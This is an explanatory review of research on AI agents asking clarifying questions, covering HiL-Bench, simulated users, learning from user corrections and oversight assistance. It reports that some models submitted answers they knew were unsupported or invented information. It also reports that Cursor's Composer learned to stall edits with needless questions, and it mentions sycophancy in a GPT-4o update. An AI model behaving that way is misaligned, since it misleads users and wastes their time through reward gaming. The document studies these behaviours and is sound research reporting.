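To fill a gap, the agent sends a question to a simulated human, played by the language model Llama 3.3, which compares the question with a list of the task's gaps. If the question targets one of them, the agent receives the missing information. Otherwise it receives "irrelevant question". In a check against human labels, 97% of the questions that Llama accepted were relevant, and it accepted 91% of the relevant ones. The simulated human is stricter than most colleagues would be, since a question can fill only one gap and a very broad question counts as irrelevant.

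### Ask-F1

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so the benchmark also counts wasted questions. Precision is the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall is the share of gaps that its questions resolve. Ask-F1 combines them:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent resolves four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 80%, but only four of its 50 questions were useful, so its precision is 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of 8% and 80% would be 44%. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would have an Ask-F1 of 80%.

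Ask-F1 weights every gap equally, which is reasonable here because any unresolved gap makes the solution wrong. It is less suitable for everyday work, where some questions yield much more valuable information than others.

### How the models of spring 2026 did

The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts (Pass@3). The first column of results covers runs where the model had all the information, and the second covers runs where it had to ask for what was missing.

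| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps found | Useful questions | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database, GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
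| Software, GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The sharp drop in solved tasks makes the models look worse at noticing gaps than they were, because a model fails a task if it misses even one gap. If a model finds each of four gaps 61% of the time, independently, it finds all four in 14% of attempts (0.61⁴). To find all four in 90% of attempts, it would have to find each one about 97% of the time.

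All four models found fewer than two in five of the gaps in software tasks. Trinh and colleagues think the models miss gaps because they know general programming practice so well that they fill them with the usual choice. An undefined business term such as "quick pit stop" is easier to recognise as a problem.

### Three ways of failing

The researchers had a language model classify more than 3,600 failed attempts, and they describe a different pattern for each developer's models.

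The GPT models mostly didn't notice that anything was missing. They asked between one and two questions per task, then worked confidently from a wrong belief. In one case, GPT-5.4 built its query on a column called "economic_resilience" even though the documentation it was given showed that the column did not exist in the working database.

Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed more gaps but asked too broadly. It asked the simulated human 6.6 questions per database task, and only about a third of them targeted a gap.

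Claude Opus 4.6 often recognised that it was stuck but didn't resolve the problem. When Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) announced the benchmark *HiL-Bench*, they highlighted that in 45% of Claude's "alignment failures", where a model pursues the wrong goal or invents information, it realised it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. That figure comes from only 20 failures on database tasks, in runs where Claude had no way to ask for help. When it could ask, the share was 40%, again of 20 failures. The behaviour was real, but 20 failures is a small sample for describing a model's character.

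Later results from Trinh and colleagues cast doubt on their claim that these patterns are stable properties of each model family. A single new release removed much of the GPT family's reluctance to ask. GPT-5.5 found 53% of all gaps, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4, while the share of useful questions stayed at 53%.

### Training a model to find the gaps

The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to seek help. The reward had these parts:

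- +0.3 for each question that targeted a gap;
- −0.1 for each question that was irrelevant or repeated one already answered;
- at the end, the share of the task's gaps that the model had found, from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model asks six questions about a task with four gaps and finds three of the gaps. It earns 3 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 + 0.75 = 1.35. A model that asks nothing earns 0. The agent that asked 50 questions to find four gaps out of five would earn 4 × 0.3 − 46 × 0.1 + 0.8 = −2.6, which is worse than asking nothing. The reward includes nothing for solving the task.

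With these rewards, a useful question in a task with four gaps earns 0.3 immediately and adds 0.25 to the final reward, while a useless one loses 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than about a 15% chance of being useful (0.1 / 0.65). This low threshold encourages asking, which suits a model that rarely asks, but a busy user might want a higher one.

The researchers trained on 120 tasks of one kind and tested the result on 30 others. Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% on database tasks and from 4% to 21% on software tasks. The share of database tasks solved rose from 11% to 24%, or about four more tasks out of 30, and the share of software tasks solved rose from 1% to 7%, or about two more.

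Training on one kind of task also helped with the other. A model trained only on software tasks reached an Ask-F1 of about 30% on database tasks, and one trained only on database tasks reached about 12% on software tasks. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the models had learned a general ability to detect uncertainty they could not resolve alone.

Learning that there is always something to ask could explain part of the transfer. Every task in training and testing had at least three gaps, so a model that had hardly asked anything before could improve in both domains just by asking more. Precision also rose when the test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks, which suggests that the model learned to choose its questions better too. Adding tasks with no gaps to the test would show whether it had learned when not to ask.

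### The leaderboard in December 2026

Newer models do far better than those in the paper. The table compares the share of tasks solved in the paper with results from Scale Labs' public leaderboard, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, as of 5 December 2026.

| Model | Leaderboard | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.7% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.3% | – |
| Grok 4.7 | 76.0% | – |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 68.0% | – |
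| Gemini 4 Argon | 62.0% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41.7% | 27% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.7% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.3% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% | 20% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.7% | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4.3% | 4% |

The leaderboard's headline score has no label, but it is almost certainly Pass@3. Nearly every score corresponds to a whole number of tasks out of 300, such as 239 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 232 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 115 for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex also match the paper's Pass@3 results of 9% and 4%, not their Ask-F1 scores of 34% and 28%.

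Four of the older models score 11 to 15 points higher on the leaderboard than in the paper, and Scale Labs gives no reason. The leaderboard's explanatory text is also older than its table and still describes Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model, with 24%. The exact amount of progress is therefore uncertain, but a rise from 38% to 80% is much larger than these discrepancies. The order of the top three models is uncertain too, because each score has a margin of error of more than four points.

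The leading models now solve about as many tasks by asking for missing information as the models from the spring solved when given all of it (77–87% across both kinds of task). If the gaps are as hard to guess as the annotators intended, then for four out of five tasks Muse Wonder 1.0 must have found every gap in at least one attempt. The best models can clearly now recognise when information is missing, at least in this test.

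But some of the progress may be specific to the test. Scale AI has published 200 of the 300 tasks, so developers can train on them or on similar ones. Pass@3 also doesn't penalise wasted questions, so a model can raise its score just by asking more often. And the test's instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it can't find something out itself.

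### The same model with different instructions

Those instructions can matter as much as the model. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in the coding products that programmers use. With default settings, OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, solved 7% of tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, solved 3%. Both products have a built-in way to ask the user a question but seldom used it. The researchers attribute this partly to software that discourages or prevents questions once the agent has finished planning and begun to write code.

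They then added the benchmark's own tool for asking and much firmer instructions, including a warning that the agent would fail if it didn't ask. Codex went from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt and solved 53% of tasks. The same warning raised Claude Code's success rate to only 12%. Claude Code responded more to a rule that forbade it to infer answers from the existing code, but its best result was only 15%.

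GPT-5.5 therefore had much of the skill needed to recognise the gaps, despite its low default scores, but it needed a strong prompt to use it. The prompts that worked best here would be a nuisance in ordinary work, because a programmer usually wants an agent to look for an answer in the code before asking. HiL-Bench rewards asking first because its annotators made sure that the code did not contain the answer.

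### Claude Code in everyday use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how often Claude Code asks questions in real work, using 500,000 interactive sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Users also interrupted more as tasks became harder, but Claude's stops increased faster, and on complex tasks Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted.

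The study also sampled 500,000 stops by Claude and 500,000 interruptions by users. Claude grouped the reasons for both, because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading the sessions. The table lists the most common reasons.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or tell it technical details it lacked | 32% |
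| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To ask what an unclear request meant | 13% | They could now manage without more help | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or other access | 12% | They preferred to do the next step on their own | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Anthropic takes Claude's more frequent stops on harder tasks as a sign that Claude has some awareness of its own uncertainty. It also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect the numbers. Complex tasks also usually have more steps, so even a model that paused at random might stop more often on them.

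HiL-Bench shows that a model can ask many questions without asking the right ones. Claude Opus 4.6 asked the simulated human 4.7 questions per software task, when the average task had 3.6 gaps, and still missed about two-thirds of the gaps. The Claude Code study has no equivalent list of what Claude needed to know. Its closest measure is the 32% of interruptions in which people supplied context or corrections. Claude might have prevented some of these interruptions by asking a question, but the study doesn't estimate how many.

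A model's ability to ask good questions matters more as users stop checking each step. New Claude Code users let it act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so they were still supervising, but they relied more on noticing a problem in time or on Claude raising it.

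### Doubt about the request and doubt about the action

An agent can be unsure because a task is hard or because the request is incomplete. If a shopper asks for black leather boots in size 9 and the shop has 200 similar pairs, the agent should keep looking. If the shopper asks only for "boots", the agent should ask which kind. An agent that reports a single confidence score may give the same low number in both cases.

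*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) separates these two kinds of doubt by changing the prompt, without any training. Before each action, the agent rates how incomplete the request is. A score of 0 means only one interpretation is possible, 0.5 means the user has left open at least one choice they probably care about, and 1 means critical details are missing. The agent then picks an action and separately rates its confidence in that action. If the incompleteness score is 0.5 or more, the agent must ask for clarification.

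Matsnev tested this with five models on simulated online shopping and household tasks, after removing details from half of the requests. Unlike HiL-Bench, this test includes complete requests, for which the agent should not ask for help. The table averages the published results for the five models. F1 combines the precision and recall of the agent's decision to ask at some point during a task. The last row shows the score an agent would get by always asking if exactly half of the requests were incomplete.

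| Method | Shopping: F1 | Shopping: right decisions | Household: F1 | Household: right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One confidence score | 0.18 | 32% | 0.39 | 58% |
| One score, remembered between steps | 0.21 | 29% | 0.50 | 63% |
| Separate scores for request and action | 0.46 | 49% | 0.68 | 68% |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 50% | 0.67 | 50% |

Separate scores worked better than a single one. In the household tasks, the agents showed some ability to tell complete requests from incomplete ones. In the shop, however, they were right only 49% of the time, no better than chance, and an agent that always asked would have had a higher F1 score. The share of right decisions ranged from 21% for GPT-OSS-120B to 72% for GLM-4.7.

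With a single score, most of the models did worse than chance in the shop, asking more often about complete requests than about incomplete ones. This may be because a detailed request is harder to match to a product, which makes the agent less confident, so it asks a question even though the shopper has already said everything necessary. Separate scores are meant to prevent difficulty in finding a product from being mistaken for an incomplete request.

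The extra instructions may make agents worse at completing tasks. Across all the tests, agents with separate scores completed 27.0% of tasks on average, compared with 28.6% for those with one score. A difference this small could be due to chance, but GPT-5.1's completion rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2% on a set of simulated websites. Matsnev found that in many of the failures the agent had spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do.

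The agents were also overconfident. With every method and on every test, their stated confidence in their actions was higher than their success rate. This is a problem for any rule that compares the value of asking with the value of acting. If the rule is to ask whenever the chance of being right is below 80%, an agent that reports 95% confidence but is right 60% of the time will never ask.

### Calculating whether to ask

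Nguyen-Hien and colleagues address the decision of whether to ask more directly in REVOIR, the assistant that simulates a user's possible replies and asks only if the expected benefit exceeds the burden. Even without examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied about 50% of preferences in the simulated kitchen. It nearly matched an assistant that always asked, while asking one-eleventh as many questions.

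The same experiments suggest that better reasoning alone may not solve the problem. When the researchers let GPT-5.4 mini reason for longer before answering ambiguous questions, it asked for clarification less often, and its answers did not steadily improve. Other reasoning models showed similar trends. The extra reasoning seems to have gone into composing an answer instead of considering whether the question had another meaning.

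Some models avoid the choice by answering every interpretation of the question. Asked who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite listed actors from four different versions. Its direct answers scored higher than those from any method that asked questions, partly because the scoring didn't penalise length. Users may want this for a short factual question, but an agent that has to buy one pair of boots or change one line of a database can't act on every interpretation.

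Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested how much their results depended on the simulated users being cooperative. REVOIR kept most of its advantage when the user gave unhelpful replies to one question in five, such as "Just go with your best guess." In 72 of 89 cases, human annotators agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was satisfactory. In most of the other cases, the annotators accepted an answer that the simulated user had rejected, so a model may need to ask real users fewer questions than the simulation suggests.

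### Doubt that doesn't lead to a question

A model may have useful information about its own uncertainty and still not ask for help. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) studied this with a puzzle in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*. A person who can see the finished pattern tells a model which piece to place, and the model has to work out which of 24 similar-looking pieces the person means.

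The researchers asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 separately how likely each piece was to be the right one. With very precise instructions, the models were as uncertain as if they were choosing between about four equally likely pieces. With vague instructions, this rose to about 16 pieces, and the error rate rose from 0% to 77%. The models' stated uncertainty therefore increased appropriately when the language was vague. Yet during the puzzle they asked for clarification on only 3.5% to 16.7% of turns, depending on the model, and usually placed a piece even when they were most uncertain.

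The models' stated uncertainty hardly changed when the set contained pieces that were easy to confuse with the right one, even though errors rose from 19% to 50%. A rule that made the models ask for help whenever they reported doubt would have missed many of these mistakes.

A further experiment with 210 people tested whether expressions of doubt from the models could warn people about mistakes. Participants read the model's messages without seeing the board and judged whether it had placed the right piece. With the original messages, they accepted 78% of the wrong placements. This fell to 36% when the researchers added a description of the piece, and an expression of doubt on turns the researchers knew were wrong. But the warnings did not improve people's decisions when the model's own uncertainty determined where they appeared. To give useful warnings, the models would need to identify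 their mistakes more accurately and mention them more often.

### What happens to the answers

None of this work shows a model retaining the answers it receives beyond the task at hand. An agent in HiL-Bench that learns what counts as a quick pit stop keeps the definition in its working text for that attempt, but starts its next attempt at the same task without it. The training experiment with Qwen3-32B changed the model's weights, but it rewarded the model for finding missing information, not for remembering the answers. REVOIR and the separate confidence scores involve no training, and Anthropic's study doesn't track whether Claude asks the same user the same question again.

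A test of whether an agent retains what it learns could put the same undefined term into ten tasks for one company and count how often the agent asks what it means. Ideally the agent would ask only once, since repeating the question wastes the user's time. The test should also include a second company that defines the term differently, to catch agents that confidently apply the first company's definition there.

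## Can people give accurate corrections and answers?

To correct a model, an overseer has to notice a mistake, know how to fix it, and tell the model. People often fail to notice mistakes, even when checking is easy. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which 180 people used an AI assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat or buying a door lock. Each saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement in the written brief. In a pilot with 21 people, six noticed a broken requirement, and only one noticed a factual error that contradicted a source.

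Questions from the assistant made people less careful. Half of the participants first answered two questions about their preferences. They felt better understood and more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the recommendations and accepted more of them unchanged, including ones with mistakes. They were especially likely to accept a mistake in a part of the decision that the assistant had asked about. For example, an assistant might ask whether someone wants to install a lock themselves, respect the answer, and still overlook the installation deadline. The questions may not be the whole cause, because the recommendations that followed them also fitted people's preferences better.

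### Ask2Decide

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) studied what people tell an agent when they already have the facts, in *From Questions to Decisions*. Their benchmark, Ask2Decide, has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and assigning nurses. The agent gets a request and some incomplete or outdated records, and a person called the operator has the missing facts. For example, the records might say vehicle 1 must return by 11:40, when today's deadline is 10:00.

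The agent can question the operator before submitting a plan and can revise a rejected plan up to twice. The operator gives facts only in response to specific questions, such as "When does vehicle 1 have to be back?", and not general ones like "Any other constraints?"

A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if it can't be carried out. Otherwise it is the fraction by which the plan falls short of the best one. The value of a missing fact is its regret:

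regret = the smallest achievable value of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't).

Regret is zero if the same plan is best either way. In a task about blending sweets, the true prices of glucose syrup and maltose both reduce the best possible profit. The syrup price doesn't change the best recipe, so its regret is zero once the other facts are known. The maltose price does change it, and its regret is 0.093, so even the safest recipe could fall 9.3% short. Many useful facts have a decoy, a similar fact about something else that leaves the best plan unchanged.

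Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. They weren't experts, so Tang and colleagues gave them notes containing the missing facts and a check of whether each plan would work. The table compares them with two simulated operators. One is a language model given only the notes and the rules for answering. The other, CalOp, imitates how often the human operators rejected plans, gave hints or supplied corrections.

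| | People | Uncalibrated simulation | CalOp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out the correcting fact after a wrong plan | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Average length of a reply, in characters | 24 | 35 | 25 |
| Final plans that could be carried out | 91.5% | 93.9% | 92.4% |
| Average loss of the final plan | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.100 |

When people left out the fact, they rejected the plan or gave a hint. A reply such as "no, that won't work" only rates the plan, even though the person could have written a correction. Some participants may have thought that volunteering a fact broke the rule about specific questions, but the uncalibrated simulation had the same rule and nearly always supplied the fact.

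The final plans were only slightly worse with people, and the difference could be due to chance. The agent could still ask a follow-up question after a bare rejection. Its first plan was unworkable more often with the uncalibrated simulation (48.5% of runs) than with people (32.9% of sessions).

### How four models did

Tang and colleagues then tested four models on all 43 tasks, with CalOp as the operator. The last two columns show the shares of useful facts and decoys that CalOp disclosed before the first plan.

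| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Loss, first plan | Loss, final plan | Loss when given every fact | Useful facts learned | Decoys learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

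All four models planned far better when given every fact at the start, so most of the loss came from missing information. An operator's knowledge is of little use if the agent asks about the wrong things, and the models were only slightly better at finding useful facts than decoys. On 17 larger tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task but learned 37% of the useful facts and 39% of the decoys.

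GLM-5.3 Flash asked hardly any questions, but rejections still cut its loss from 0.98 to 0.62. Tang and colleagues therefore use the first plan to measure how well a model asks questions.

### What simulated users leave out

Much of the evidence that asking questions helps comes from simulated users who know exactly what they want and say so. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), the simulated user supplies the exact text that the researchers removed from the task. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues gave their simulated user the intended meaning of its request and had it answer only from that. In HiL-Bench, the simulated human gives the missing information whenever a question targets it.

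*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 language models in the role of customer across 165 customer-service tasks. The AI agent serving them succeeded 63.6% of the time when people played the customer. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, succeeding as much as 77.8% of the time with one of them.

The simulated customers were more polite than people and gave more details at once. A person might write, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulation gives a full name, an email address, an order number and a date. About 29% of people's messages were very short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. In a small test, Zhou and colleagues tried to fix this by describing real customers' habits in the prompt. The simulation became more realistic in some ways but less realistic overall.

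These differences affect whether a model should act first or ask first. In the earlier example, a model was 70% sure what a request meant. A right result was worth 10 points, each reply from the user subtracted 2, and the user corrected every wrong guess. Acting first earned 9.4 points on average, and asking first earned 8.

Now suppose the other 30% is spread over many readings, and 43% of users reject a wrong attempt without supplying the fact, so the task fails. Acting first then earns 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (0.57 × 8 − 0.43 × 2), or about 8.1, hardly better than asking. If the agent responds to a bare rejection by asking a specific question and gets the fact, the average recovers to about 9.1. So when moving from simulated users to real ones, a method that waits for people to volunteer corrections will probably lose more than one that follows up.

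Simulated users are still useful for comparing many systems cheaply. In Ask2Decide, replacing one simulated user with the other improved some scores and worsened others. With both, however, missing information made far more first plans unworkable. Zhou and colleagues recommend repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check that the main conclusions hold.

### Corrections in ordinary conversations

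People also correct chatbots without being asked. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in a sample of real conversations. In a random sample from WildChat, a public collection, 30 of 34 users gave feedback in their second message. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, where many users are testing models, 43 of 74 did. Feedback was even more common later in the conversations, and little of it was praise.

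These rates overstate how often users supply a correction. Liu and colleagues counted rephrased requests and requests for more detail as negative feedback, and their sample left out people who gave up after one answer. About 6,000 of the roughly 20,000 WildChat conversations used in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* ended after one answer.

Developers also have to find the feedback in users' messages. When Liu and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini this task, it found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback. Praise can also be misleading, because some users praised a model for complying with a harmful request.

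Corrections can help a model a great deal. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers to difficult questions, mostly about code and mathematics. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with different amounts of feedback. The table shows how often they fixed the planted error.

| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
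|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is a problem | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the problem is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling Qwen3-8B only that something was wrong provided about a third of the benefit of a full correction, so people who leave out the correcting fact still help, but much less than they could.

On 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, the share of problems resolved rose from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen. These figures are less certain. A machine judge decided whether each revision did what the user had asked, a test that favours revisions by a model that had read the request. The judge agreed well with human annotators on the planted errors but poorly on the real feedback (0.81 against 0.24, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

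### Does training on users' corrections help?

Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write new answers to prompts that had drawn negative feedback, using either the prompt alone or the prompt and the user's feedback. They then trained two older 7-billion-parameter models on the answers. The table gives the results for WildChat.

| Model and test | Before training | New answers without feedback | New answers with feedback |
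|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, MT-Bench | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Mistral, MT-Bench | 3.09 | 5.77 | 6.32 |
| Vicuna, WildBench | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildBench | −19.0 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Training on feedback improved performance on MT-Bench, a set of short questions, but reduced it on WildBench, which has longer and more detailed ones. Liu and colleagues suggest that this training teaches a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is a disadvantage when the instructions are already clear.

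Don-Yehiya and colleagues attribute some of the field's disappointing results to machine judges. In real conversations where only the revision made with feedback had resolved the user's problem, their judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. It seemed to favour stylistic changes over substantive corrections. This may explain why Liu and colleagues' reward model, when comparing new answers directly, also preferred those written without feedback. It explains the WildBench result less well, because those questions had no user feedback to satisfy. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training but did not train a model.

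Newer training methods have done better. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* trained four models on 14,000 conversations and reports mostly small gains. Qwen3-8B rose from 83.9% to 85.0% on a test of following instructions. Qwen3-4B had the clearest loss, falling from 9.0% to 7.8% on a set of hard prompts, though it gained 8.2 points on a general chat test. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also found that training on users' own feedback clearly improved how well a model served the individual user.

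A correction that is right for one user can be wrong for another. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan, a model shouldn't make every pasta recipe vegan. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' data, a model classified only 47.9% of negative feedback as something that should apply to everyone who asks the same question.

A single message can also mix several kinds of feedback. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each message into parts and sort them by asking whether every fully acceptable answer to the original request would have to meet the point:

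- If so, as with a factual correction, training changes the model's default behaviour.
- If the point is compatible but optional, such as a wish for a cooking analogy, a separate component learns when it applies.
- If the point is unclear or unrelated, such as a new request for a poem, the model learns nothing from it.

Users' edits need less of this interpretation because they show exactly what the user changed. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) points out that an edit combines several kinds of feedback. The edited text is an example to copy, and it is also preferable to the original. But the people whose edits a developer collects may have different preferences than the people who later use the model.

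### What companies do with user feedback

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated in March 2026). ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of industry case studies, describes an OpenAI system that treats a reply such as "No, that's wrong because…" as negative feedback. Inferring feedback this way gave OpenAI two to three times as much feedback to analyse and helped expose one ChatGPT personality's tendency to mention goblins. However, the system reduces a detailed correction to something closer to a thumbs-down, and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025.

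The coding company Cursor trains its agent, Composer, on how people respond to it in real work, because it finds users much harder to simulate than computers. Cursor can produce a new version every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to be kept, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. But at one point Composer learned to put off edits by asking unnecessary questions.

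Cursor also trained its code-suggestion model on whether users accepted its suggestions. The model now makes 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate is 28% higher. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and see fewer they don't want. These simple ratings made the model more useful and took users no extra effort. None of these companies' accounts compares training on written corrections with training on ratings from the same users.

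### Time and annoyance

Writing corrections takes more effort than making comparisons. Even for short summaries, annotators in Scheurer and colleagues' study took about three times as long to write a critique as to make a comparison. Public evidence on more difficult work is scarce. Lambert calls the collection of human preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process, and notes that as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

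Users, unlike annotators, aren't paid for their time, and they tend to write as little as they can. Half of the human replies in Ask2Decide were 15 characters or shorter. Short replies can answer specific questions well, but they leave little room for reasons, which a model may need to apply a correction elsewhere.

Research on robots and interactive software, reviewed by Amershi and colleagues in *Power to the People* (2014), found that people can tire of being questioned. When a robot chose its own questions, the people teaching it found the constant stream of questions annoying and one-sided, and some lost track of what the robot had learned. In *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (2012), Cakmak and Thomaz compared asking whether an action was right, asking for a demonstration, and asking which features of a task matter. People tended to see questions about features as the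 smartest.

More recent work on chatbots also shows a trade-off. Zheng and colleagues cite studies in which good clarifying questions improved people's searches and poor ones hindered them. In another study they cite, questions increased users' trust and confidence but took more mental effort.

### When the best question is the hardest to answer

Since cases that are hard for a model are often hard for people too, selection rules can favour the questions that people answer least reliably. The information in an answer depends on both the model's uncertainty and the person's reliability:

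information gained = H(predicted reply) − H(reliability of the person).

H is again the entropy in bits. Suppose a medical assistant can ask a nurse one of two questions:

| | Routine question | Borderline question |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant's confidence in the likelier answer | 80% | 50% |
| Chance that the nurse answers correctly | 95% | 65% |
| Information if the nurse were always right | 0.72 bits | 1.00 bits |
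| Information from the nurse's actual reply | 0.49 bits | 0.07 bits |

A rule that assumes perfect answers picks the borderline question, which provides about a seventh as much information as the routine one.

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, had a learner request feedback on the actions it was least sure about. This sped up learning in most of their tests, which included simple games and a simulation of blood sugar control in diabetes. But the feedback came from simulated trainers, and the method assumes each trainer is equally reliable on every question, so it can't detect when a normally reliable person is guessing on the hardest cases.

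A better rule would use an estimate of how reliably the person can answer each question. Developers can also ask easier questions or let people say they don't know.

### Work beyond the overseer's skill

Ratings of difficult work have the same problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues wanted people to compare revised answers about code and mathematics, but a small trial showed this was too hard because the answers were too long for annotators to track small details and the subjects required too many kinds of expertise. Even when annotators only had to check whether a known error was gone, they lacked the knowledge to judge 16 of 110 cases.

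One response is to give overseers an AI assistant. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) reported that a model's written criticisms helped people find 50% more flaws in summaries on average. The criticisms helped even with summaries that people had deliberately written to be plausible but misleading. OpenAI also warned that this assistance could amplify subtle biases or inconsistencies in the assistant. The 50% figure doesn't measure how often people accepted false criticisms.

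Assistants have improved much since then, but so has the work they check, and an assistant may miss the same errors as the model it reviews. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested this by having Gemini 3 Flash choose between two revisions, only one of which had fixed a planted error. It chose correctly 87.7% of the time for errors it could fix without feedback, and 72.2% for errors it could fix only with feedback. The test used a model as the judge, not a person with an assistant, but it suggests that assistance will be weakest on the flaws the model can't find itself, where a human correction would be most valuable.

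Wang and colleagues found that strong models often chose the better answer for a faulty reason, so an overseer who copies an assistant's criticism could pass on a false explanation along with a correct verdict. Assistance should work better when the overseer can check each criticism, for example by running a program on an input that supposedly breaks it.

### Combining overseers who disagree

Developers can reduce errors by asking several people, but a simple majority treats a careful expert and a careless guesser alike. Dawid and Skene published a remedy in 1979, which estimates the right answers and each person's reliability together. In outline, it works like this:

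1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess.
2. Estimate each person's reliability from how often they agree with the current answers.
3. Work out the answers again, giving more weight to reliable people.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

If a person is right with probability C, and people's mistakes are independent, their vote multiplies the odds of the answer they chose by C / (1 − C). Suppose one overseer who is right 90% of the time approves a program, and three who are right 60% of the time reject it. If the program was equally likely to be good or bad before the votes, the odds that it is good are now 9 / (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5), or about 2.7 to 1. That is a probability of about 73%, even though the majority rejected it. A vote from someone who is right half the time doesn't change the odds, and a vote from someone who is usually wrong is evidence for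 the opposite answer.

Erskine and colleagues use the same weighting in reinforcement learning. Their method updates its estimates of trainers' reliability as feedback arrives and combines the weighted feedback with the task's reward. The reward can help when many trainers give poor feedback.

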